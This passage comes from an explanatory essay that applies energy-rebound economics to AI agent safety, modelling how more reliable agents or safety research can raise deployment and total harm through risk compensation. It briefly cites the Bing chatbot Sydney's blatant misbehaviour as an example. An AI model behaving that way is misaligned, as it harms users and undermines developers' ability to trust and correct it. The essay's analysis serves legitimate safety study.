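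People also switch away from things that have become relatively more expensive, which the usual definition of indirect rebound leaves out. This could matter a lot for agents, because if firms move work from an unreliable agent to a reliable one, the reliable agent takes more actions, but the unreliable agent's failures on that work disappear. A developer that looks only at its own product would overestimate the rise in N.

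Rebound also applies to time. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell note that faster transport lets people travel further, which uses up some of the time it could have saved. They cite figures for US car travel in which the driver's time costs more than six times as much as the fuel. Cheaper fuel lowers the total cost of such travel only slightly, so time can limit how much more people drive when cars become more fuel-efficient. For AI agents, the comparable input is the time a person spends reading and approving their work. A safety gain that lets reviewers skip most of this reading could increase use far more than the saving on failures alone would suggest.

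### Effects across the economy

Gillingham and colleagues divide economy-wide rebound into a price effect and a growth effect. To illustrate the price effect, suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, and better engines would cut this to 90 million at the old price. Lower demand makes the price fall, so buyers use another 3 million barrels a day. The price effect therefore offsets 30 percent of the original 10 million barrel saving.

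The price effect can never offset all 10 million barrels saved. Sellers accept the lower price only because they are selling less than before. If sales returned to 100 million barrels, the price would return to its old level and the extra buyers would have no reason to buy. This is why Gillingham and colleagues say that the price effect alone cannot cause backfire. Their argument assumes that the supply curve slopes upwards, meaning that producers require a higher price to supply more.

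The closest AI equivalent is the market for dealing with failures. If the largest deployers' agents delete fewer files, companies that restore lost data have less work and may cut their prices. Failures then cost other deployers less, so they might run more agents or check them less. This effect has the same limit, because prices stay down only while the companies have less data to restore than before. The effect does not occur where nobody pays to repair the harm.

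The market for computing power may behave differently. More agents need more computing, and if suppliers struggle to expand, the price of computing rises and holds back agent use elsewhere. If larger volumes instead make computing cheaper, because suppliers can spread their fixed costs over more use, the limit on the oil price effect would not apply.

The growth effect is behind most claims of backfire, including Jevons's. Gillingham and colleagues describe three ways this effect can happen. The first is a shift between sectors, in which more productive energy raises returns in industries that use a lot of it, so they grow relative to others. Safer agents could likewise favour industries that can hand much of their work to agents, such as software and customer support, so that agents do a larger share of the economy's work.

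Efficiency gains can also affect energy use through induced innovation. Lighter materials developed for aircraft might end up in cars, for example, and such spillovers can raise or lower energy use. Similarly, a permission system developed for coding agents could make payment agents safer, which would lower p. It could also lead banks to start using payment agents, which would raise N.

Finally, money that people no longer spend on energy can pay for new activity. This adds to the economy only if workers and equipment would otherwise stand idle, which is more likely in a recession than in a boom. With AI agents, the equivalent is money that firms no longer spend on refunds and repairs.

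*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that growth effects from AI may fully cancel its efficiency gains in resource use. That is possible, but Gillingham and colleagues found no convincing evidence that growth effects cause backfire even for energy, where researchers have looked for it for decades. The Breakthrough Institute's *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound*, a reply to an earlier version of their paper, objects that the paper concentrates on households, although producers use about two thirds of the world's energy. The objection matters for AI agents too, because firms can reorganise production around a new input in ways households can't.

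### Safeguards that cost something

An efficiency improvement required by policy may raise the product's price, unlike what Gillingham and colleagues call a "zero-cost breakthrough". British building rules, for example, required condensing boilers, which cost £200 to £300 more than ordinary ones when Dimitropoulos and Sorrell wrote their paper. The higher price offsets some of the extra use that lower fuel bills encourage.

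Dimitropoulos and Sorrell add a term for this to their formula. It is the response of useful work to equipment costs, multiplied by the percentage rise in those costs for each one percent gain in efficiency. The same term, applied to an agent's running cost, can determine whether a safeguard backfires. Suppose ε would be 1.2 if an improvement in reliability were free, but each one percent rise in R adds 0.5 percent to the running cost, and use falls by 0.8 percent for each one percent rise in that cost. The safeguard then has an elasticity of 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so it reduces total harm, although the same improvement would have increased harm if it were free.

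Delay can discourage use of an agent, just as a higher price can. If a person must approve every payment over $1,000, the agent will make fewer harmful payments, but the firm will also have less reason to let it handle thousands of payments. A measure that adds enough expense or delay could even produce negative rebound, where harm falls by more than the improvement in p alone would predict.

How much the extra cost of an efficient model damps rebound depends on who pays it. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect no damping where a subsidy covers the whole extra cost, and more rebound than usual where a subsidy makes the efficient model the cheaper one. A developer that absorbs the cost of its safeguards, or sells its safest model at a discount, would also encourage more use. Other changes to the product can affect use too. Gillingham and colleagues cite a Mexican programme that subsidised the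 replacement of old appliances, after which households with new air conditioners used more electricity than before. They suggest this may be because the new machines were better in other ways, such as being quieter.

*General Equilibrium Rebound from Energy Efficiency Innovation* (Lemoine, 2018) models an economy in which all prices adjust. In this model, if improving energy efficiency lowers the productivity of other inputs, and labour accounts for a much larger share of value than energy does, many of the economy-wide effects change sign and could reduce energy use further.

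Whether it is good to damp rebound depends on the aim. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) responds to the objection that a tax on tokens would hold back useful demand for AI, and suggests applying the tax only after AI has begun to transform economic growth. For someone trying to limit total harm, less induced demand is part of the benefit, although the useful work that firms give up is still a loss.

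### Saunders and the production function

Harry Saunders developed the formal theory behind the debate about backfire. His results depend on how easily firms can replace other inputs with energy. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much a firm can produce from given amounts of labour, capital, energy and other inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly firms change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. When σ is zero, firms use inputs in fixed proportions, just as a taxi company needs one driver for every taxi on the road.

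Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*, showed that standard growth theory allows backfire. Sorrell (2014), in *Energy Substitution, Technical Change and Rebound Effects*, sets out the result for a common production function that groups labour and capital together and treats energy separately. If s is energy's share of total cost, and the price of energy and the amounts of labour and capital stay fixed, then

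Rebound = σ/(1 − s)

With energy at 5 percent of costs, rebound is zero when σ is 0, about 53 percent when σ is 0.5, and 105 percent when σ is 1. If the same function instead groups energy with capital or with labour, rebound always exceeds 100 percent, however easily firms can substitute between the groups.

This explains much of the argument about Saunders's work. According to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology, one of the functions he used put no limit on how far energy could replace other inputs, so in theory a firm could make its product from energy alone. The Breakthrough Institute's reply quotes Gillingham and colleagues as writing that the 1992 analysis finds "by construction" that backfire will occur, and answers that it occurs only when σ is high. (The 2015 version of Gillingham and colleagues' paper says "can occur".) The reply is right about functions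 in which σ can vary. But Saunders himself has made the broader complaint that the choice of function can determine the result. In *Fuel conserving (and using) production functions* (2008), he compared eight functions and warned that researchers can do this inadvertently.

A model of AI deployment can have the same problem. It will predict a strong response to better reliability if it assumes that agents can replace any amount of human work, and a weak one if it assumes that a person must set up and approve every batch of agent work. The actual response probably varies by job. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI to evaluate work in organisations, predicts that cheaper evaluation will lead organisations to buy more of it in total, but only if much demand is unmet and complementary costs don't dominate. It warns against treating the Jevons analogy as a law, and allows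 that routine evaluations might become abundant while high-stakes ones stay scarce.

Lemoine also found that backfire is much more likely when efficiency improves in the energy supply sector, because this makes energy cheaper for every other sector. A possible AI equivalent is an agent that builds and tests other agents. If it becomes reliable enough to work with little supervision, new agents could become cheaper in every industry at once. Studying only that agent's actions and failures would miss most of the effect.

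### Where the analogy fails

A driver pays for every litre of fuel, so a more efficient car saves the driver money on every trip. A company may pay little or nothing when its agent harms someone else, for example by leaking a stranger's records. If it pays nothing, a lower failure rate saves it no money and gives it no cost-based reason to use agents more. Such a company may already run more agents than it would if it had to pay for the harm. Safety could still affect how much it uses agents, for instance if customers demand fewer errors or a regulator allows only agents that meet a certain standard.

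Harm to others also weakens the usual defence of rebound. Gillingham and colleagues consider rebound normally beneficial, because people drive or heat more only when they gain from it, and society loses only if the harm to others exceeds those gains. In the opening example, the safer agents fail once in 20,000 actions and each failure costs $500, so the expected harm is 2.5 cents per action. If outsiders bear that harm and an extra action earns the company 1 cent after running costs, the company will take the action and society will lose 1.5 cents. If the action earns 4 cents, society gains even though total harm from AI rises.

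Drivers also see the price of fuel whenever they fill up, whereas few users of an agent see its failure rate. Gillingham and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether seeing the price affects how drivers respond. One study found that drivers respond less to efficiency than to fuel prices, another found no difference, and a third found a stronger response to efficiency, perhaps because people expect an efficiency gain to last.

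Failure rates are much harder to observe than fuel efficiency. If an agent fails harmfully once in 10,000 actions, a small firm that uses it for 1,000 actions has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. If the failure rate halves, that chance rises to 95 percent, which the firm could hardly notice from experience. The much larger company in the opening example would notice the change within a day, if someone detects and records its failures. Small users therefore have to rely on reputation, published tests or the developer's claims, which can be wrong. A driver who overestimates a car's efficiency soon learns of the mistake from fuel bills, but a firm that overestimates an agent's reliability can keep expanding its use for a long time, increasing total harm without any gain in safety.

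## Why are more reliable agents used more, and when does the response fade?

An agent that fails less often is cheaper to use, even if its developer charges the same for it, because the firm that deploys it spends less on refunds and repairs. Some jobs that used to lose money then become profitable, so firms use the agent more. Firms may also refuse to use an agent until its failure rate falls below some limit, and they may give a more reliable agent longer tasks. Each of these mechanisms implies a value for the deployment elasticity, ε.

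### The full price of an action

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compare language models by what each query costs the organisation that deploys them. They add the cost of generating an answer to the chance of a mistake times the "price of error", which is what the organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. They also charge for delay and for queries that the model declines to answer. Leaving those two aside, the full price of an action is

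Full price = c + pL

where c is the running cost and L is the loss that the deployer bears from one failure. The loss share, φ, is the part of the full price that comes from failures, or pL/(c + pL). If an action costs $1 to run, a failure costs $100 and 2 percent of actions fail, the full price is $3 and the loss share is two thirds.

Zellinger and Thomson use their formula to choose the best model for a given job. Predicting how much the organisation will then use the model takes one more quantity, and the arithmetic from here on is not theirs. Let η be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in use when the full price rises by one percent. A one percent gain in reliability takes one percent off pL, which takes φ percent off the full price, which raises use by η times φ percent. So

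ε = η × φ

With a loss share of two thirds and an η of 3, ε is 2, and a small safety gain increases total harm. In general, backfire happens only when η is above 1/φ. Since φ is always below one, lower prices alone cannot cause backfire when η is one or less.

Anything else the deployer spends on each action, including staff time to set up and review the work, belongs in c and makes φ smaller. Driving time limits the rebound from fuel efficiency in the same way, and Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect that rebound to shrink further as wages rise. They know of few studies that show this, and other researchers have criticised the one they cite.

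Zellinger and Thomson think the loss share is usually high. They conclude that errors probably cost far more than running the models, and advise most firms to buy the most powerful model available. They put the price of an error at perhaps $1 for an online shop's search engine and over $100 for a hospital's medical notes. If a query costs one cent to run, failures cost the shop more than running the model until the failure rate drops to 1 in 100. For the hospital, that point is 1 in 10,000. Buyers' behaviour partly fits this view. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reports that many users pay extra for quality or stability, and that better reliability often increases a model's use as much as a lower price does.

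Their calculation for medical diagnosis shows that L leaves out the patient's loss. They take $500,000 as the cost of a malpractice suit and estimate, in effect, that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so each error costs the hospital $333 on average. (Elsewhere in the same passage they put it at about $1,000.) The patient may lose far more. Severity, h, includes the patient's loss, but φ depends only on L. A rule that made hospitals pay for more of the harm would raise L.

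Data on AI prices are easy to misread here. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one for AI models. But their customers were responding to the running cost, not the full price. A one percent cut in c lowers the full price by only 1 − φ percent, so the elasticity they measured corresponds to η × (1 − φ). Dividing one formula by the other gives

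ε = (elasticity with respect to running cost) × pL/c

If the measured elasticity is 1.1, a safety gain backfires once expected failure losses exceed about nine tenths of the running cost. Mistaking 1.1 for η would put that threshold at ten times the running cost. But Demirer and colleagues compared different providers' prices for the same model, so part of the response was probably customers switching provider, in which case the whole market's response would be smaller.

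### Total harm rises and then falls

Suppose that a job costs $1 to run, that a failure costs the deployer $100, and that η is 3 at every price. Suppose also that customers would want 1 million jobs a day at a full price of $1. Counting each job as one action, and using invented figures throughout, the model gives:

| Failure rate | Full price | Loss share (φ) | ε | Jobs per day | Failures per day |
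|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.00 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 4,600 | 231 |
| 2% | $3.00 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 37,000 | 741 |
| 0.5% | $1.50 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 296,000 | 1,481 |
| 0.1% | $1.10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 751,000 | 751 |
| 0.01% | $1.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 971,000 | 97 |

As engineers cut the failure rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, failures per day rise more than sixfold. Below 0.5 percent they fall. Harm peaks where ε is exactly one, which for a constant η above one is where

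pL = c/(η − 1)

In this example, that is an expected failure loss of 50 cents per job. Because daily failures rise and then fall as agents become more reliable, comparisons over long periods can be misleading. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 percent fails one-twentieth as often per job as one with a rate of 2 percent, yet it causes slightly more failures a day.

The response fades because the full price cannot fall below the running cost. At a failure rate of 0.5 percent, perfect reliability would cut the price only from $1.50 to $1, which would raise use 3.4-fold. At 0.1 percent, it would raise use by a third. Engineers can still divide the failure rate by ten or a hundred, but doing so would save customers little.

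Treating η as constant is a simplification, because demand also responds less as people get enough of what they want. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from better household heating to decline rapidly once rooms are warmer than 22°C. They add that poorer households respond more, since they start further from the warmth they want. Similarly, a firm that already hands every invoice to an agent has less room to expand its use than one that has only tried agents on a few invoices. So η could be high at first and low later, which would make the peak come earlier.

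The early rise does not depend on η being 3. Suppose instead that customers won't use the agent at all at a full price of $6, and that each dollar off the price adds the same number of jobs. Use then starts when the failure rate drops below 5 percent, and harm peaks at 2.5 percent. As reliability improves, harm rises and then falls under any demand curve on which customers stop using the agent above some price, because an agent too unreliable for anyone to use does no harm, and neither does one that never fails. The failure rate at which harm peaks varies, and so does whether a given product has passed that point.

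### Cheaper running costs prolong the response

When the running cost falls, failures make up more of the full price, and harm peaks at a lower failure rate. If a job in the example costs 10 cents to run instead of $1, the peak moves from a failure rate of 0.5 percent to 0.05 percent. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the loss share rises from 0.09 to 0.5 and ε rises from 0.27 to 1.5. A firm with that failure rate had passed the peak when the job cost $1. At 10 cents, further gains in reliability increase harm again until the failure rate reaches 0.05 percent, even though the agent's reliability did not change when the running cost fell.

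*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) announces a price cut of that order, 80 percent, for GPT‑5.6 Luna, the company's cheapest model of that generation. For a customer whose running cost is all model fees and whose loss share is 0.2, a cut of that size raises the loss share to 0.56. With an η of 3, ε rises from 0.6 to 1.7.

If running costs and failure rates keep falling in the same proportion, the loss share stays constant and the response through price does not fade. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, probably faster than failure rates fell. But they also found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant, because customers moved to better models as older ones became cheaper. The running cost of the agents firms use may therefore have fallen much less,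 especially where agents use more tokens per action or staff review the results.

Lower running costs also raise use directly, whatever happens to reliability. This increase counts as autonomous growth when measuring whether the safety gain backfired. Lower costs also have a separate effect on ε, so a safety gain that would have reduced harm at last year's prices might increase it at this year's.

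### Adoption thresholds

Many organisations won't use an agent for a job until its failure rate falls below a limit they have set, whereas the price model assumes that customers adjust smoothly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that a job may need a success rate of 80, 99 or even 99.9999 percent before AI is useful for it.

Suppose that each use tolerates some maximum failure rate, and that deployers adopt the agent for every use whose limit it meets. Total use then depends on how many uses become available as p falls. If their volume is proportional to 1/p raised to some power a, the elasticity is simply a:

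N ∝ p^(−a), so ε = a

If a is 0.5, a hundredfold gain in reliability raises use tenfold and cuts failures to a tenth. If a is 1.5, the same gain raises use a thousandfold and failures tenfold. Nobody has shown that real use follows this curve, and it can't do so over a wide range, because there is only a finite amount of work to give agents.

Real limits probably come in clusters, since firms copy each other's standards and regulators set round numbers. Suppose an agent does 1 million actions a day with a failure rate of 1 in 990, and banks that would add 400,000 actions a day require 1 in 1,000. If reliability improves by one percent, the banks start using the agent and failures rise from about 1,010 to 1,400 a day. The developer would then need a failure rate of roughly 1 in 1,390 to return to the original number of failures. Between clusters, usage barely responds to reliability (ε is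 close to zero), so every safety gain reduces harm in full. Measuring the response there would give no warning of the next jump.

These limits can follow from profitability. If a use earns the deployer v per action before costs, it is profitable as long as c + pL is below v, so the highest tolerable failure rate is (v − c)/L. In this case, adoption thresholds are the price mechanism applied to each use separately, and adding the two elasticities would count the same effect twice.

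The formula also implies that as agents become more reliable, the uses with the most expensive failures become worthwhile last. Suppose each use earns 10 cents per query above its running cost and would bring 100,000 queries a day. At Zellinger and Thomson's three prices of error, shop search is then worthwhile at failure rates up to 10 percent, medical notes up to 0.1 percent and diagnosis up to 0.03 percent.

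| Failure rate | Uses that pay | Failures per day | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Shop search | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | Shop search, medical notes | 200 | $10,100 |
| 0.03% | Shop search, medical notes, diagnosis | 90 | $13,000 |

The number of failures falls by 91 percent, but the loss rises thirteenfold. Usage triples while reliability improves 33-fold, so ε averages about 0.3, far below the threshold of one. That threshold assumes constant severity, and here the average cost of a failure rises from $1 to $145. The volumes and margins are invented, and a different mix of uses would give a smaller increase. But wherever deployers take on riskier work as agents improve, looking only at N and p will make the outcome seem safer than it is.

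For some uses, models already appear to be past the point where more reliability would increase use much. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, while customers who want translation or role-play mostly choose much less capable ones. They ranked models by capability rather than reliability, but their finding suggests that better models open up few new translation tasks and may open up many new programming tasks.

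### Longer tasks

A more reliable agent can also take on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation METR, sorted 170 mostly technical tasks by how long they take people, then tested how often AI agents completed them. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

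Ord proposed a simple explanation of the results, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work. Minutes here are measured by how long a person would need. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50 percent horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Ord reasoned that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing any of them fails the whole task.

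In this model, the length of task that an agent completes with probability s is

Length = half-life × ln(s)/ln(0.5)

The task length for a success rate of 80 percent is about a third of the half-life. For 90 percent it is about a seventh, for 99 percent about a seventieth, and each additional nine divides it by ten. As in the formula from Sinha and colleagues, halving the chance of failure doubles the length at every success rate.

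If a firm accepts a 10 percent chance of failure per task, it may respond to more reliable agents by lengthening its tasks until the chance of failure is back at 10 percent. Actions per task then grow in proportion to reliability, which alone contributes an elasticity of one. If the firm runs as many tasks as before, a tenth of them still fail, so the safety gain doesn't change the number of failures. Any increase in the number of tasks then causes backfire. In the earlier example that split N into four factors, actions per task contributed 0.40. Replacing this with 1 raises the total elasticity from 1.15 to 1.75, so doubling reliability would raise failures by 68 percent instead of 11.

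Longer tasks do not always increase the total number of actions. If a firm used to give an agent eight one-hour pieces of a project and now gives it the whole project at once, the agent takes about as many actions as before, because actions per task rise eightfold while the number of tasks falls to an eighth. The two elasticities cancel. Any rise in failures would come from losing the checks that staff used to make between the pieces. N grows only if the agent takes over work that people did themselves or that nobody did.

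Firms have a strong reason to give agents longer tasks when the half-life grows. *Agent economics*, a rough estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the half-life is the only parameter that matters much for whether agents are worth using. To see why this could be true, take a simplified case in which a firm reruns a failed task until the agent succeeds, checking is free and failed attempts do no damage. If an hour of the agent's work costs a sixteenth as much as an hour of a person's, the agent is cheaper for tasks of up to four half-lives. Halving the agent's running cost raises this limit by a quarter, to five half-lives, while doubling the half-life doubles the limit.

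The response stops if firms run out of longer tasks, or if they prefer to keep tasks the same length and have fewer failures. A firm that keeps tasks the same length has an elasticity of zero for this factor.

### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well overall as METR's more complicated one, though better for some models than for others. He ran no formal test and called the result merely suggestive. His curve assumes a constant chance of failure, which implies that the 80 percent horizon is about 3 times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but Kwa and colleagues had already found it to be 4 to 6 times shorter.

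In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, that lets the chance of failure change during a task. The chance is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, which seemed to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the early part of a task.

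The difference is largest for firms that need high reliability. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99 percent horizon of about nine minutes, and a k of 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the curve with k, and Ord reports that it gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times longer. He therefore considers these horizons "deeply uncertain".

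The curves may not show how the risk of failure changes within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks can produce the same pattern even if the chance of failure is constant throughout each one. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of a hundred hours. As task length increases, the success rate drops quickly over the first few hours because the agent fails the hard tasks, then drops slowly. The combined results make it look as if the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

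Zhao avoids the problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the chance of failure is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row at one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once at two-hour tasks. If the chance falls as a task goes on, the agent should do better on the two-hour tasks, because it is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the evidence clearly pointed to a falling chance of failure. For all five of the most capable models in the older of two releases, it pointed to a rising one. The evidence from the newer release was less clear. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten most capable models in that release showed a clear rise.

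This is a preprint by one researcher, and its conclusions rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One is that the spread of difficulty is the same among long tasks as among short ones. Another is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues. If longer tasks are also harder in kind, the chance of failure could appear to rise within a task when it doesn't. Zhao suggests checking this by testing agents on the same task cut off at several lengths.

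For a firm that holds its success rate fixed, the disputed value of k affects how much longer its tasks become. If engineers halve the chance of failure at every point in a task, tasks can become 3.2 times as long when k is 0.6, twice as long when k is 1, and about 1.6 times as long at Zhao's median estimate for the newer data. (These multiples are 2 to the power 1/k, and neither author calculates them.) Total failures are the same in all three cases, because the firm lengthens its tasks until one in ten fails again. The total therefore depends only on how many tasks the firm runs.

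### Failed tasks and harmful failures

METR's tests record whether an agent completed a task, and most ways of failing hurt nobody. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and looked for, among other behaviours, agents repeating an action that had already failed. That wastes time and money, but it doesn't count as harm in p. Zellinger and Thomson's price of error also covers any wrong answer, so the loss share for harmful failures alone is smaller than their figures suggest.

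The distinction between harmful failures and all failures matters a great deal for the task-length mechanism. Suppose an agent fails at one step in 100, and one in 100 of those failures is harmful, so that p, the chance of a harmful failure per step, is 1 in 10,000. A new permission system halves the harmful failures and leaves the rest unchanged. Reliability doubles, but the overall chance of failing at a step only falls from 1 percent to 0.995 percent. A firm that wants a fixed success rate can therefore make its tasks only about half a percent longer, so total harm falls by almost half.

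If the developer instead makes the agent more capable, halving the harmless failures and leaving the harmful ones unchanged, the firm can almost double the length of its tasks. Since p has not changed, total harm almost doubles too. Use grows when the failures that customers notice become rarer, and a developer can reduce harmful failures without reducing those much. The risk is greatest when a single release reduces both harmful and harmless failures, because customers respond to the better success rate by handing over more work, and the safety gain has to offset the harm from all of it.

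## What happens when a developer chooses how much risk to take?

A firm that uses agents mostly takes the available models as they are, while the developer decides how capable a model to release and how many people may use it. If the developer's researchers make progress on safety, it can either release the planned model at lower risk or release a more powerful one at the original risk. Choosing the more powerful model is a form of risk compensation, which is best known from research on everyday driving and motor racing.

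### One developer choosing alone

Philip Trammell, co-author of *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a deliberately simple model of this choice in 2024. Other people do an amount S of safety work. The developer sees S and picks C, which stands for how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys the AI, or both. The chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S)

This has the same form as the earlier survival formula, with C in place of the number of actions and 1/S in place of the risk per action. S therefore corresponds to reliability, and the percentage rise in C for each one percent rise in S corresponds to the deployment elasticity, ε.

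The developer's utility is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. The constant k is how much better the developer considers a world without its AI than a catastrophe. Its expected utility is

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives 1 − (C + k)/S = 0, so the best choice is

C = S − k

If S is below k, the developer releases nothing. Above that point, each extra unit of S adds one unit of C, and the elasticity is

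ε = S/(S − k)

Putting the chosen C back into the survival formula gives e^(−1 + k/S). When k is zero, ε is exactly one and survival stays at e^(−1), or 37 percent, however much safety work anyone does. When k is above zero, ε is above one and more safety work lowers the chance of survival. With k = 1:

| Safety work (S) | Chosen C | ε | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | not defined | 100% |
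| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 1.14 | 42% |
| 30 | 29 | 1.03 | 38% |

Had the developer kept C at 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 would have raised survival from 61 to 78 percent.

The developer reacts so strongly because it compares proportional gains with proportional losses. A small increase in C raises its utility after survival at the proportional rate 1/(C + k) and lowers its chance of survival at the proportional rate 1/S. Doubling S halves the rate of loss, so the developer raises C until C + k has doubled. When S doubles from 2 to 4, C + k also rises from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3.

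Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. With k = −1, the chance of survival rises from 22 to 29 percent as S goes from 2 to 4.

The developer's choice is rational by its own standards. With k = 1, the same doubling of S raises its expected utility from 1.21 to 1.89. But for someone who puts k at 10 and otherwise agrees with the developer, expected utility falls from 6.7 to 6.1. Both figures are well below the 10 they would have had if the developer had released nothing.

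Trammell measures C in units of the developer's utility, so C isn't simply a number of actions. Suppose, as an extension of his model, that the hazard is instead N/S, where N is the number of actions, and that the developer's benefit grows only with the square root of N. With k = 1, tripling S from 4 to 12 then makes the developer quadruple N from 1 to 4. Survival still falls, from 78 to 72 percent, though diminishing returns make the backfire milder.

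### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

A developer that insists on a 61 percent chance of survival can have a C of 1 when S is 2, and a C of 2 when S is 4. Trammell therefore describes safety work as reducing the risk that comes with a given level of capability.

He compares the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, she will probably buy more of them, and she may buy fewer potatoes if she thinks one vegetable is about as good as the other. In the model, carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival. When k is zero, each is worthless to the developer without the other, and it chooses the same amount of survival even as capability becomes easier to obtain. When k is larger, survival has some value of its own, which makes the two closer substitutes, so the developer gives up some survival for more capability.

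The result depends on the assumption that safety work makes more capable systems safer in the same proportion as less capable ones. Trammell tries another survival curve with this property, and survival at k = 0 is again constant, at two thirds instead of 37 percent. A measure that helps only at modest levels of capability has a different effect. Starting from S = 2 and k = 1, suppose a technique halves the hazard for any C up to 1 and does nothing beyond that. The developer stays at C = 1 because it would lose the whole benefit by going further, and survival rises from 61 to 78 percent. All else equal, Trammell prefers work that improves the safety of systems that developers were about to release anyway, without making it much safer to release the ones they were holding back. He acknowledges that there are other good reasons to work on the most capable systems.

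### Misjudged risk

In Trammell's model, risk compensation occurs even if the developer knows the risk exactly. People often explain it as overconfidence, in which someone thinks a safety measure works better than it does and takes too much risk, but overconfidence need not change the direction of the effect. For example, a developer with k = 1 that always believes S is twice its real value picks C = 2S − 1. Survival is much lower than if the developer knew S, but safety work still reduces it, from 22 percent when S is 2 to 17 percent when S is 4.

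Survival also depends on whether the developer correctly judges the size of a safety improvement. When k = 0, accurate beliefs keep survival at 37 percent as S rises from 1 to 2. If the developer instead believes that safety has quadrupled, it quadruples C and survival drops to 14 percent. If it believes that safety has risen by only 41 percent, it raises C by 41 percent and survival rises to 49 percent. This is why Trammell favours safety work that developers underrate, though he notes that a technique can hardly help if they do not know about it.

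Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe several ways to misjudge an improvement. For example, a technique may work on present models but fail on more capable ones, while its early success persuades people that AI risk in general is low. They cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, whose blatant misbehaviour Microsoft could apparently have reduced by training it on human feedback. They suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the episode drew attention to the problem without doing much harm. This judgement is speculative and concerns a single case.

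### When more capability stops being useful

In the model, the developer can keep gaining from ever larger C, which Trammell regards as unrealistic. Even if safety were no concern, more capability and wider deployment would eventually cost more than they brought in. If C has a ceiling of 3, the developer in the table reaches it at S = 4, where survival is 47 percent. After that, the developer gains nothing by raising C further, so survival rises with S, to 69 percent at S = 8 and 90 percent at S = 30.

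The chance of survival is therefore U-shaped, falling until the developer reaches the ceiling and rising afterwards. Aviation probably followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for mass travel, further work made each flight much safer, and there was little to gain by flying more recklessly. (Trammell thinks the sudden stop at the ceiling is too neat, since even a very safe technology leaves some room for a response.)

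The ceiling limits the developer's response much as the running cost limited the response of customers.

### The dangerous valley

Trammell's developer may well care about everyone's survival, but it accepts too much risk because it values the alternative less than others do. A developer that escapes part of the loss has a more ordinary reason to accept too much risk.

Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and benefit nobody else, and a disaster would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion. The developer expects to gain from a release if the chance of disaster is below 50 percent, but society as a whole expects to gain only if it is below 5 percent. If the chance is 60 percent, the developer doesn't release the system and nobody is harmed. If safety researchers cut it to 30 percent, the developer releases the system, and society takes on an expected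 loss of $6 billion in return for the $1 billion.

Guest and colleagues call the range between those two limits a "dangerous valley". Safety work does harm if it moves a system into the valley but not across it. Work that gets the system across leaves society mostly safe. They add that a developer can enter the valley by misjudging the risk, and that the same problem can occur before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training.

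Trammell's model contains a valley too. With the developer's k at 1, the person whose k is 10 is worse off than with no deployment at every S between 1 and about 17. Beyond that, the benefits of AI are large enough to make up for the risk by this person's standards, even though the chance of survival never recovers. (That calculation uses the version without a ceiling.)

The size of the valley depends on how much of the loss the developer bears. If it had to bear the entire $20 billion in the example, it would wait until the risk fell to 5 percent, and there would be no valley. Guest and colleagues suggest licences and similar rules to bring the two limits closer together. They still support alignment research and expect its benefits to far outweigh these problems if governments and funders take precautions.

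### Competition between developers

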